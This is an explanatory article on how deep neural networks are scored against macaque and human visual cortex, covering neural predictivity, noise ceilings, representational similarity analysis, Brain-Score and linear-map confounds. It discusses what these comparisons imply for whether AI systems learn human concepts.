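# What comparisons between deep networks and primate visual cortex imply for learning human concepts

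## Why compare neural networks with the visual cortex?

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers to make its answers more accurate. The visual cortex is the region at the back and lower sides of the brain that processes visual information from the eyes. In the early 2010s, engineers built networks that could name the objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. Neuroscientists soon found that activity inside these networks resembled activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and people, although nobody had trained the networks to imitate a brain. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), an early comparison, reported that networks could represent objects about as well as the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a part of the visual cortex involved in recognizing objects.

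The resemblance matters outside neuroscience because it bears on whether machines will learn the concepts people use. A concept here is a way of grouping things that a system applies to new cases and uses to predict or act. For example, someone who can recognize an unfamiliar dog and expects it to bark has a concept of a dog. If a brain and a trained network form similar groupings independently, that is some reason to expect more advanced AI to form them too. But the resemblance might be shallow, in which case a machine could use our words correctly for years and then apply them to something no person would.

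### One photograph in the brain

Suppose a macaque monkey looks at a photograph of a brown dog on a lawn. Signals travel from the eye through a relay in the thalamus to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, then through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. This chain of areas, called the ventral stream, supports object recognition. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) reports that each area responds about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, so activity specific to the picture has spread through much of IT cortex about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye. A monkey can report what it saw in as little as 250 milliseconds.

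Neurons at different stages respond to different features. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* gives the usual outline. V1 neurons respond to short edges at a particular angle and place, such as a stretch of the dog's back or a blade of grass. Many V4 neurons respond to the curvature of an object's boundary. Neurons in IT cortex combine information over larger parts of the picture and respond to more complex shapes.

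At the end of the chain, the pattern of activity across many neurons identifies a dog. The evidence that DiCarlo and colleagues reviewed is against a single "dog neuron." Most IT neurons respond to many different objects, and one fairly typical cell fired strongly to about a tenth of 213 pictures that had no obvious feature in common. The pattern of activity that an image produces in a brain area or a network layer is called the image's representation there.

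The brain needs all this machinery because the same dog can produce very different patterns on the retina. When the dog turns its head or walks into shade, the pattern changes almost completely, but the brain must still recognize the same dog. DiCarlo and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. The firing rates of *n* neurons form a list, (*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ), which can be treated as one point in a space with *n* dimensions. The responses to all possible views of the dog form a surface in that space, and the responses to all views of a cat form another. In the retina and V1, these surfaces are tangled together like crumpled sheets of paper. By IT cortex, they are flatter and further apart, so a simple rule can separate them. The rule multiplies each rate by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and classifies the image as a dog if the sum, *w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ, exceeds a threshold.

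When experimenters apply such rules to real recordings, a few hundred IT neurons are enough to identify objects accurately, even when the objects change position and size. Neurons from earlier areas do worse. The stream puts the information about the dog, all of which was already on the retina, into a form that a simple readout can use. There is also causal evidence. Damage to IT cortex can impair an animal's ability to tell complex objects apart, though the deficit is sometimes mild or absent, and artificially stimulating IT neurons biases what a monkey reports seeing.

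### The same photograph in a network

A computer receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, typically 224 by 224 points with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. A unit, the network's rough counterpart of a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and in most designs passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. A layer is a set of units that take their inputs from the layer before. In the convolutional networks that dominated the early comparisons, a unit in the first layer takes input from only a small patch of the picture, and the layer applies the same weights at every location. Units in later layers combine the results over larger and larger areas. The final layer has one unit for each category, and the network's answer is the category whose unit has the highest value.

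Training sets the network's weights. They start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses. For each photograph, the training program compares the network's answer with the correct label, calculates which way to move every weight to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly. It repeats this many millions of times. For most of the 2010s, the standard source of photographs for training and testing image classifiers was ImageNet. Its most commonly used version has about 1.3 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds.

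*Non-uniqueness Phenomenon of Object Representation in Modeling IT Cortex* (2020) describes the standard method, which is to train a network only to categorise objects, then use the activity of its second-to-last layer to predict how IT neurons respond to other pictures. Researchers call the accuracy of these predictions neural predictivity. The network itself is not trained on brain recordings, so its design does not guarantee a good match, and finding one is a discovery about the two systems.

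The layers of a network also match the stages of visual cortex in order. Bao, Li and colleagues (*An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence*, 2026) recorded from 8,794 units (single neurons or small clusters of them) in V1, V2 and V4 while two macaques viewed 1,000 photographs, and compared the results with earlier recordings from IT cortex. Early layers best predicted responses in V1 and V2, intermediate layers best predicted V4, and the deepest layers best predicted IT cortex. Earlier studies, reviewed in *STSBench* (2026), found much the same order.

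The two systems also differ in how signals travel and in what they can learn from. Signals in a basic image classifier run one way, from the pixels to the label, whereas the cortex has dense connections running back from later areas to earlier ones. DiCarlo and colleagues treat the first rapid wave of recognition as largely one-way, but also describe a rival view that gives feedback a central role. Almost nothing an animal sees comes with a label, so DiCarlo and colleagues suggest that the brain may instead learn from the order in which views arrive, since views that follow one another closely usually show the same object.

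### Why vision is the test case

With pictures, researchers can give exactly the same input to a monkey, a person and a network, measure activity inside all three, and compare their behaviour. Comparing how people and machines represent fairness or danger might be more interesting, but researchers cannot record a monkey's neurons while it considers fairness.

*Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) compared responses to 92 pictures of objects, using recordings from 674 inferior temporal (IT) neurons in two monkeys and functional MRI scans of four people. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, so it averages over a great many neurons. No neuron in a monkey corresponds to a particular point in a human scan, so the team identified which pairs of pictures produced similar activity within each brain, then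 compared those similarities between species. They matched closely. In both species, pictures of animate things formed one cluster and pictures of inanimate things another, with faces and bodies as separate groups among the animate.

The collections have since grown much larger. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) draws on a bank of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Three people viewed 8,740 of the photographs in an MRI scanner. Four others viewed 22,448 during magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and gives much finer timing than MRI. More than 12,000 people online made 4.7 million judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. *An extensive dataset of spiking activity to reveal the syntax* (Papale, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds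 recordings from V1, V4 and IT cortex in macaques for over 25,000 images from the same bank. In the *Triple-N Dataset* (2025), five macaques viewed 1,000 photographs that people had already viewed in a scanner.

These data cover the same images but seldom the same individuals. Most of the people who made the odd-one-out judgments were not scanned, and the brain data come from a handful of subjects, each measured extensively. The correspondence between monkey IT cortex and any one human region is also likely but not established. Even so, hardly any other kind of concept has evidence from neurons, scans and behaviour together.

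### Two expectations about what learners will find

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world's structure leads many kinds of learner to the same high-level concepts, including the ones humans use. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides it into three parts.

The first is that the world can be summarised. For most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. If balls bounce around in a sealed box, their exact positions soon become unpredictable, but their number, their total energy and the volume of the box stay fixed, and a distant observer can use only these few quantities. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the example of a wheel, which would take more than 10²⁶ numbers to describe atom by atom, although a driver needs only a handful.

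The second part is that people use those summaries, and words like "wheel", "tree" and "dog" are names for them. The third is that many learners find them, whatever their internal design. Wentworth regards the first two parts as empirical claims and the third as a more mathematical one, which theorems might partly settle.

An AI would share our concepts only if all three held. For example, every capable learner might find the same simple summaries of the world, but people might not use them. Sharing concepts matters in practice because human wishes are about dogs, trees and other people, and hardly ever about atoms. It is much easier to tell an AI what to protect if it already groups things the way we do.

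The rival view is that a learner may predict very well using concepts foreign to us. Training rewards a network for labelling its photographs correctly, whatever rule it uses. If most dogs in the training set have fur and stand on grass, a rule about fur and grass will get nearly all the photographs right. A reader's comment under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* adds that learning methods are built to favour some rules over others that fit the same data, and that a network's answers seem to vary less smoothly with its input than human perception does. This leaves room for adversarial examples, which are images with slight alterations, usually imperceptible to people, that make a network give the wrong answer.

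A middle position is that two learners may share a concept because their data and the pressures on them were similar, and may stop agreeing when these change. Such a concept is a convergent abstraction. Networks trained on people's photographs are obvious candidates for learning such concepts, because people chose what was worth photographing.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks of quite different designs should group images as people do, match people more closely as they become more capable, and still agree with them on unfamiliar kinds of image. The rival view predicts good agreement on ordinary photographs but disagreement wherever the usual cues conflict. Because both views predict agreement on ordinary photographs, finding it does little to decide between them. Failures to agree are not decisive either. A network trained only on still pictures with 1,000 labels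 is a narrow learner, so a defender of the hypothesis can reply that it never needed our concept of a dog. That reply is reasonable for the networks of 2014, but it would be much weaker if large networks with richer training failed in the same way.

### What "the same concept" can mean

Suppose a network and a person both answer "dog" to the photograph of the dog on the lawn. They might have the same concept in any of four senses:

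- Their internal activity is similar, so that images close together in one system's representation are close together in the other's, or activity in one predicts activity in the other.
- They give the same answers on ordinary images.
- They use the same cues. Both go by the dog's outline, say, and neither depends on the fur or the lawn.
- They give the same answers on images that someone has built to expose differences between them.

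Agreement in one sense does not guarantee agreement in another. A network that relied on fur and grass to recognise dogs would give the same answers as a person on nearly every family snapshot while using different cues, and the difference would show only on an unusual picture, such as a dog-shaped outline filled with wood grain. Comparing internal activity does not remove this problem. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines representational alignment as the extent to which two systems' internal representations agree, and lists as an open problem whether more alignment makes behaviour more alike. Any measurement of internal similarity also depends on the images used, and two systems can match on all of those images but differ on others. Agreement on images built to expose differences is the hardest to achieve, and it comes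 closest to the definition of a concept as something a system applies to new cases.

A further difficulty is that many comparisons of internal activity use monkeys, which share much of this cortex with us but not all our concepts. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (Mur, Meys and colleagues, 2013), 16 people arranged 96 photographs on a screen, placing similar objects close together. The arrangements partly matched activity in human IT cortex, with a correlation of 0.39 across pairs of pictures. But they separated humans from other animals, and man-made from natural things, much more sharply than the IT activity did. Human IT activity was more similar to monkey IT activity than to human similarity judgments.

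Some of the categories in IT cortex may be visual rather than conceptual. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* (Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues, 2013) found that similarity of shape explained the responses of a population of monkey IT neurons better than membership of a meaningful category did. Animals tend to be shaped like other animals, so a purely visual code could produce much of the apparent division between animate and inanimate things. *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe* (Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto, 2025) describes how IT cortex also sends signals to areas in the medial temporal lobe and to the frontal cortex. A network that reproduced IT cortex perfectly could still lack whatever those areas contribute to a person's concept of a dog, such as the knowledge that a dog is a pet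 and a wolf is not.

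## How is a network scored against the visual cortex?

A network layer can have many thousands of units, while the electrodes in a monkey's IT cortex record from perhaps a couple of hundred sites. No unit naturally corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers compare the two in other ways. They can combine all the units in a layer to predict each neuron's responses, or they can use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to check whether the same pairs of images produce similar responses in the layer and in the brain area.

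### Predicting a neuron from a layer

The first method gives a score called neural predictivity. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) used it to create a public ranking of networks. The recordings came from two macaques that viewed 2,560 greyscale images, each showing one object, such as a face or a chair, on an unrelated background. Each image appeared about 50 times, for a tenth of a second each time. For each of 168 recording sites in IT cortex and 88 in V4, the team averaged the firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, which gave one number per image.

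The same images then go through the network, and a program stores the activity of every unit in one layer. For a single site, the researchers assume that

*y* = *Xw* + *ε*

where *y* is the list of the site's responses, *X* is a table with one row per image and one column per unit, and *w* is a list of weights, one per unit. The last term, *ε*, is whatever the weighted sum fails to capture, including noise in the recording. The weighted sum acts as a synthetic neuron, and fitting means finding the weights that bring it closest to the real one.

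Plain least squares, which minimises the squared errors, runs into trouble when there are more units than images. Many different sets of weights then reproduce the recorded responses exactly, noise included, and most of them predict new images badly. Ridge regression deals with this by putting a price on large weights. It selects the *w* that minimises

Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ · *w*)² + *λ* Σⱼ *w*ⱼ²

where *x*ᵢ is the layer's activity for image *i*, and a larger *λ* keeps the weights smaller. In simulated brain scans, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, chose *λ* by leaving out one training stimulus at a time and keeping the value that gave the best predictions. Schrimpf and colleagues used a relative of ridge regression, partial least squares, which compresses the layer's activity into 25 combinations of units. The purpose is the same.

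The score is based only on images that were not used in the fitting. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, fitted the weights on nine-tenths of the images, predicted responses to the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every image had been held out. A site's score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, and an area's score is the median over its sites. For most networks, both teams tried many layers and reported the best one for each area, which makes a good match somewhat easier to find.

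### Allowing for noise

Suppose the predictions correlate at 0.56 with a neuron's recorded responses. Even the best possible model would score below 1, because the neuron fires a little differently each time the monkey sees the same picture of a dog, and no model that takes only the image as input can predict the difference. The highest score that any model could reach is called the noise ceiling.

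To estimate it, researchers divide the repeats of each image into two halves at random, average each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across images. Say the result is 0.47. Each half contains only half the data, so the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), adjusts the figure to what the full set of repeats would give, which here is 0.64. This is the neuron's reliability. It means that 64% of the variance in the averaged responses comes from differences between the images, and the other 36% is noise. A perfect model would capture all of the first part and none of the second, so its correlation with the recordings would be √0.64, or 0.8. In symbols,

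ceiling = √(*σ*ₛ² / (*σ*ₛ² + *σ*ₙ²/*n*))

where *σ*ₛ² is the variance due to the images, *σ*ₙ² is the noise variance on a single showing, and *n* is the number of showings.

Dividing 0.56 by 0.8 gives a corrected correlation of 0.70. Squaring that gives 0.49, so the network explains about half of the variance that any model could explain. Papers report both kinds of figure, and the same result looks better as a correlation than as a share of variance explained.

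It is easy to forget the square root and divide 0.56 by the reliability, 0.64, which gives 0.875 instead of 0.70. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) mentions this confusion as a known source of inflated results. It may affect the 2018 Brain-Score figures. Schrimpf and colleagues compared a best IT score of about 0.61 with a ceiling of 0.817, but the procedure they describe for the ceiling yields a reliability. If 0.817 is a reliability, the highest reachable correlation was its square root, about 0.90, and the best network explained roughly 45% of the explainable variance, not 55%.

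The estimated ceiling can be wrong even with the right formula. Maier and colleagues derived how the common estimators behave, then checked the results on simulated recordings, where the true ceiling is known, and on real fMRI and EEG data. The split-half method works well if the brain responds the same way at every showing, apart from independent noise. But if a picture becomes familiar, or the repeats come from different sessions or people, part of the real signal looks like noise and the estimated ceiling is too low. Averaging over more repeats shrinks this error in proportion to 1/*n*. Another common method correlates each person's responses with the average of everyone else's, and its estimate stays too low however many people take part.

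If the ceiling is set too low, the network's corrected score will be too high. If the true ceiling in the example were 0.9, the corrected correlation would be 0.62, and the network would explain 39% of the explainable variance instead of 49%. One popular estimator, which extrapolates to an infinitely large pool of subjects, can greatly underestimate the ceiling. Maier and colleagues think this may explain why models often score above the ceiling, which should be impossible. When researchers have only a lower bound on the ceiling, they recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the score divided by that bound. In the example, it would run from 0.56 to 0.70. Their real data came from scanners and scalp electrodes, so the size of the error in recordings from monkey neurons is unknown.

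The usual ceiling may be too high. It measures how consistent a neuron's responses are across repetitions, but monkeys differ, and Schrimpf and colleagues doubted that a single model could predict every individual's neurons. Agreement between monkeys might be a fairer standard, but the researchers could not estimate it with only two animals.

### Comparing similarities

RSA requires no fitting in its basic form. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used it to compare monkey neurons with human scans. In the standard form, laid out in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, researchers make one table for the brain area and another for the network layer, then correlate the two. Each table has a row and a column for every image, and each entry is the difference between the activity patterns that two images produce. As *Representational geometry* explains, researchers don't have to decide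 which neuron corresponds to which unit.

A toy example uses three photographs: a dog on a lawn, a cat on a sofa and a car on a lawn. Its IT cortex has five neurons, of which four fire for animals and one fires for grass. Its network layer has ten units, of which one responds to animals and nine respond to grass. A simple measure of the difference between two photographs is the number of neurons or units whose activity changes between them.

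| Pair of photographs | Difference in IT cortex | Difference in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 1 | 9 |
| Dog and car | 4 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 5 | 10 |

The dog is closest to the cat in the cortex but closest to the car in the network. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.5. The network's neural predictivity would still be perfect, because every neuron has an exact copy among the units and regression can put all the weight on that copy. Regression only requires the layer to contain the right features, while RSA also requires them in the right proportions.

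Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine networks with fMRI scans of 24 people who viewed 62 images (1,891 image pairs). Reweighting the networks' features to fit the scans improved the match by 124% on images and people not used in the fitting. They concluded that training on ImageNet does not by itself give features the prominence they have in human IT cortex.

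This matters for whether networks share our concepts. The imaginary network contains the distinction between animals and cars, and a researcher who knows the right weights can read it out. But without that reweighting, the network groups the dog with the car.

RSA is stricter in some respects, but it doesn't predict the responses of individual neurons. Regression does, which is why Schrimpf and colleagues considered neural predictivity the strongest comparison then available. Gao and colleagues tested how well each method identifies the right model. They generated artificial responses from one set of 20 features, then checked how often each method scored that set above a version with five features replaced. When the responses were a weighted sum of the features, the correct set scored higher 94% of the time with regression and 85% or 92% with RSA, depending on the type of correlation. When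 the responses depended on a curved function of the similarities between stimuli, it scored higher 96% of the time with regression and 99% or 83% with RSA, depending on the measure of distance. In simulated scans, reweighting the features raised the scores of right and wrong models alike, without consistently making it easier to tell them apart.

### The first good model of IT cortex

Before 2014, researchers could predict V1 neurons fairly well but had no comparable model of IT cortex. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues looked for one by building thousands of small networks with one to three layers and random weights. The networks differed in 57 settings, such as the size of the patch from which each unit took its input. The team tested them on 5,760 images of objects in eight categories, using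 recordings from 168 sites in IT cortex and 128 in V4.

Networks that categorised the objects better also predicted IT neurons better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 among networks optimised for categorisation. The best categorisers predicted the neurons as well as networks selected specifically to predict them.

Yamins and colleagues then built a larger, four-layer network, choosing its design by its performance on a separate set of objects. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT cortex, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and the layer below explained 51.7% of that in V4. The team used neural data only to fit the final weights.

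IT neurons tend to prefer some categories to others, so the team tested whether category information alone could explain the network's match to them by replacing the network's activity with the correct labels. The labels predicted IT neurons better than chance but significantly worse than the network did, and they explained essentially nothing in V4. Much of the match must therefore come from visual features that the labels leave out.

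Yamins and colleagues also reported an RSA result close to the noise ceiling, even for categories they had left out of the fitting. But they computed the network's table of differences from the synthetic neurons, after regression had reweighted its features, so the imaginary network with nine grass units would have passed that test too.

### Comparing mistakes

Researchers can compare a network's answers directly with people's, without recording brain activity. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, tested 1,472 people, five macaques and several networks on 2,400 images of 24 objects. Each person or monkey saw an image for a tenth of a second, then saw pictures of two objects, such as a dog and a zebra, and chose the one that had been in the image. The monkeys used touchscreens in their home cages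 and were rewarded with juice. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each network to name the 24 objects, then compared the probabilities it gave to the two options.

The team first compared which objects people, monkeys and networks confused. All three tended to mix up camels and dogs, for example. Each group's score was its noise-corrected correlation with the pooled human results. The monkeys scored 0.77 and every ImageNet-trained network scored above 0.8, so on this measure the networks resembled people as closely as the monkeys did. A separate set of five people scored 0.94, and a model that worked from raw pixels scored 0.41.

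The results changed when the researchers looked at single images. Some photographs of a camel are harder than others, perhaps because of the animal's pose or position. To isolate this variation, the researchers subtracted the average difficulty of each pair of objects, leaving only differences between images of the same object. The five people now scored 0.77 and the monkeys 0.75, but the best network scored 0.53. Squaring the scores shows that the network explained about 28% of the explainable variance in human performance, and the monkeys about 56%.

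Rajalingham and colleagues tried to improve the agreement by giving the network an input that was sharpest in the centre, like the retina's, by using a different final classifier, and by training the network further on artificial images like those in the test. None of these simple changes improved it significantly, and training on artificial images alone made it worse.

Networks of different designs also departed from human performance in similar ways, sharing about 70% of the explainable variance in those departures. This seems to fit convergent abstraction better than the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the networks converged on a pattern that monkeys and people do not have. Their training is a likely reason, because they had all learned from ImageNet, and further training on other images changed the pattern more than changing the design did.

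### One score for neurons and behaviour

Brain-Score, which appeared a month later, combined both kinds of evidence. Schrimpf and colleagues averaged three numbers for each network: neural predictivity in V4, neural predictivity in IT cortex, and agreement with people on single images, measured with the human data from Rajalingham and colleagues. These are some of the 2018 results, before division by the ceiling.

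| Network | V4 | IT cortex | Behaviour | Average | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0.245 | 0.488 | 57.7% |
| CORnet-S | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.382 | 0.544 | 74.7% |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.378 | 0.549 | 75.9% |
| Ceiling, as reported | 0.892 | 0.817 | 0.497 | | |

AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in vision in 2012, predicted IT neurons almost as well as DenseNet-169, the network with the best overall score. But AlexNet's mistakes were much less like people's. A good neural score therefore did not guarantee human-like behaviour, even on images of the same kind. Scores have risen since, as networks and their training sets have grown, but researchers still disagree about what a high score shows.

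CORnet-S was an attempt to build a network more like the brain. By 2018 the leading networks had up to several hundred layers, which are hard to match to the handful of areas in the ventral stream. Kubilius and colleagues used four blocks and assigned them in advance to V1, V2, V4 and IT cortex, so they didn't have to search for the best layer. The last three blocks are recurrent, meaning each block's output goes back through it before moving on. For example, signals pass through the V4 block four times. Unlike the cortex, the network has no connections from later areas back to earlier ones.

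A network that works in steps can also be tested on timing. In monkeys, the category of some images takes longer to become readable from IT cortex, and these images tend to be hard for networks. Kubilius and colleagues measured when each image's category became readable in CORnet-S, and found a correlation of 0.25 with the monkeys' timing. They added this correlation to Brain-Score as a fourth part. CORnet-S then came first, with an average of 0.471.

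CORnet-S's lead depended on the new timing part of the score. Networks without recurrence produce no timing, so they automatically scored zero on it. With that zero and its 2018 results on the other three parts, DenseNet-169 would average about 0.41, but without the timing part it would be slightly ahead of CORnet-S. A separate analysis that left timing out gave better evidence for recurrence. When the team varied the design of CORnet-S, having at least a few recurrent steps mattered more to the score than anything else they changed.

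Kubilius and colleagues also tested whether the ranking held on new data. Networks' IT scores correlated with their original scores at 0.87 when new monkeys viewed the same images, but at only 0.57 when the images were photographs of everyday scenes instead of pasted objects. A network's place in the ranking therefore depended considerably on which pictures the monkeys saw.

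## What does a high score show?

A network might predict the activity of IT cortex without processing pictures as the cortex does, just as a table of past tides can predict the time of tomorrow's high tide without containing anything about the moon. Most researchers who rank networks by neural predictivity care about the processing, so they need a reason to infer that a network works like the brain because it predicts the brain's activity. Since 2025, several groups have tested that inference, mostly by measuring how well one brain matches another and holding networks to the same standard.

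### As close as one brain is to another

It is unfair to expect a network to match a monkey's brain activity better than a second monkey's does. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit as the passing standard. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if an observer can't tell its answers from a person's. The NeuroAI Turing Test also requires that the machine's internal activity differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's activity differs from another's.

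To run the test, researchers choose a measure, such as neural predictivity or RSA, and compute it between every pair of animals, then between the network and each animal. The network passes if the two sets of scores do not differ significantly and the network's scores are not systematically worse.

This standard is more lenient than the noise ceiling. Feather and colleagues estimate that, on a widely used set of recordings from macaque IT cortex and on some human fMRI data, the best networks predict an individual's responses about 90% as well as another individual's responses do. A network can therefore come close to passing while leaving much of the explainable variance unexplained, because a second monkey's neurons would too. Feather and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn little more from these datasets and need harder ones. The gap is still wide elsewhere, for example in part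 of the monkey's frontal cortex. No network passes the whole test, which also covers behaviour.

A pass can be weaker evidence than it seems. A network passes the statistical part of the test if researchers find no significant difference, which is easy with few animals. Two monkeys give at most two scores between animals and two between network and animal. A standard rank test on four numbers cannot produce a p-value below about 0.33, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so every network would pass that part. A network may also pass or fail depending on which measure researchers choose.

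### Forty-seven models and ten people

That is roughly what happened in the broadest test so far, *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026). The team compared 47 trained models with 19 visual regions, using fMRI scans of ten people who had watched about 1,100 three-second videos. The regions included V1, later areas of the ventral stream, and areas outside it that process motion and space. The team used 1,000 videos to fit the regressions and choose each model's best layer for each region, and kept 102 for the final scores.

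The models with the highest scores were trained on very different tasks. V-JEPA 2 learned to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled videos, CLIP to match 400 million images with their captions, and VGGT to work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene from one or more views. In most brain regions, several models tied for the highest score. Höfling and colleagues counted a model as tied with the leader if its average score fell inside the leader's 95% confidence interval, which they estimated by resampling the ten people. When a model that matches captions ties with one that works out three-dimensional layout, their scores don't show which of them, if either, computes what the brain region computes.

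How the models compared with other people's brains depended on the measure. With regression, the best models predicted a person's scans at least as well as another person's scans did in almost every region. With RSA, they fell short. The best model reached 57% of the person-to-person score in V1 and 86% in V6, a region outside the ventral stream.

Even the regression result is less impressive than "better than a brain" suggests. One person's scans are noisy, which makes them poor predictors of anyone else's, while a network's activity has no measurement noise. When the team averaged nine people's scans to predict the tenth person's, the score the networks had to match rose substantially. The networks' scores were also low in absolute terms. In V1, the best network explained only about 17% of the variance in the recorded responses. Höfling and colleagues point out that there are many more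 ways to match a brain poorly than to match it well, so ties are to be expected when all the scores are low.

### One region against all the others

The tied models may all have arrived at the brain's solution by different routes. Höfling and colleagues devised a further test that bears on this, called alignment pattern analysis. One person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well, V4 less well, and later areas worse still. A region's alignment pattern is the list of how well it matches each of the 19 regions in other people. These patterns were very consistent from person to person and differed from region to region. In six regions, they also resembled the brain's physical wiring, measured in separate scans of 1,065 people, more closely than chance would explain.

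A layer that works like V1 should have the same pattern of matches across brain regions as V1. The researchers therefore measured how well each model's chosen layer matched all 19 regions, and correlated those scores with the corresponding brain region's own pattern. In the invented example below, a score of 1 means that the layer matches a region as well as one person's region matches another person's.

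| | Match to V1 | Match to V4 | Match to a late area | Correlation with V1's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.37 |

The two models would tie in an ordinary ranking for V1. But Model B's layer matches the late area even better than it matches V1, so the layer must contain features that V1 lacks.

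In the real data, every model matched the brains less closely than the brains matched each other. The models with the best ordinary scores often did not have the most brain-like patterns, and the V-JEPA models had patterns that matched poorly in most regions. Under regression, V-JEPA layers predicted V1 and later areas about equally well, although V1 neurons respond to much simpler features. When Höfling and colleagues required a model to be among the best on both ordinary scores and patterns, far fewer models qualified for most regions, and V-JEPA no longer qualified for most of them.

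So the tied models had not converged on one brain-like solution. It is less clear how much this counts against them. The brain spreads its processing over several areas, and a layer that combined the features of all those areas would fail the test even if every feature were right. Failing shows that the network organises its features differently from the brain, which is a less serious fault than lacking them.

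### How a linear map hides differences

Regression can give two systems a high score when they do different things. The reason is easiest to see in a very small network, and Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the mathematics for networks with two layers of weights and no other processing. Such a network turns an input *x* into hidden activity *h* = *W*₁*x*, and then into an output *W*₂*h*. Its answers depend only on the product *W*₂*W*₁. For any invertible matrix *Q*, the replacements

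*W*₁ → *QW*₁ and *W*₂ → *W*₂*Q*⁻¹

leave the product unchanged, because *Q*⁻¹ cancels *Q*. The network gives the same answers as before, but its hidden activity is different. Braun and colleagues used the freedom in the weights to arrange the hidden activity for a set of items into the outline of an elephant, without changing a single answer. They did much the same with a more realistic network that had learned to read handwritten digits. Its hidden activity for 1,024 images came to resemble a picture of two elephants, while it still put every training image in the same class.

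If two networks differ only by *Q*, regression undoes the difference and gives a perfect score. RSA may give a low score, even though the two networks always produce the same outputs.

The reverse case matters more here. Imagine that network A calls something a dog because of its outline, and network B because of the grass around it. Suppose that both hidden layers keep all the information in the input, and only the output weights pick out what each network uses. Then there is a matrix *W*_A⁺ that recovers the input from A's hidden activity, and

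*h*_B = *W*_B *W*_A⁺ *h*_A

where *W*_A and *W*_B are the two networks' first-layer weights. This is a linear map, so regression will find it and predict B's hidden activity perfectly from A's. The two networks will still disagree about a dog on a sofa.

In simulations, Braun and colleagues found that linear predictivity depended mainly on how much irrelevant information the hidden layers kept, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. RSA was no more reliable in general, because when networks kept irrelevant information, their RSA scores drifted unpredictably even if their outputs never changed.

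Requiring a network's answers to survive random noise in its own weights removed this freedom, because its hidden activity then has to reflect the structure of the task. Requiring the answers to survive noise in the input, or to be accurate on new data, did not have this effect. Brains and networks might converge for this reason, since connections between real neurons fluctuate and some common training methods favour small weights, which has a similar effect to weight noise. That would make some of the observed resemblance meaningful. But the proofs cover only linear networks, and a researcher would need evidence about the pressures on both systems, which a predictivity score does not provide.

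Real recordings show signs of the same problem. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons from AlexNet, once after training on ImageNet and once with random weights. Training improved the predictions only modestly. They then capped the number of units the regression could use for each neuron, varying the cap from 5 to 1,000. With few units, the trained network predicted responses much better, and the random network narrowed the gap only when the regression could use hundreds. Much of an untrained network's score in V1 therefore seems to come from the regression combining many arbitrary features to fit each neuron's response.

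Two equally accurate predictions can also get different things right. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, studied fMRI responses in areas V1 to V4 of eight people who had viewed 515 photographs several times. They treated each response as a point in a space and identified the directions in that space along which a region responded reliably. They then measured how fully trained and untrained versions of the same network captured those directions, comparing versions whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.01. In 23 of 29 such pairs, the two versions differed more on this measure than 90% of similarly matched pairs of human brains did. The trained version usually captured more, so training had made the network more like a brain in a way that prediction accuracy did not show.

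### How flexible should the map be?

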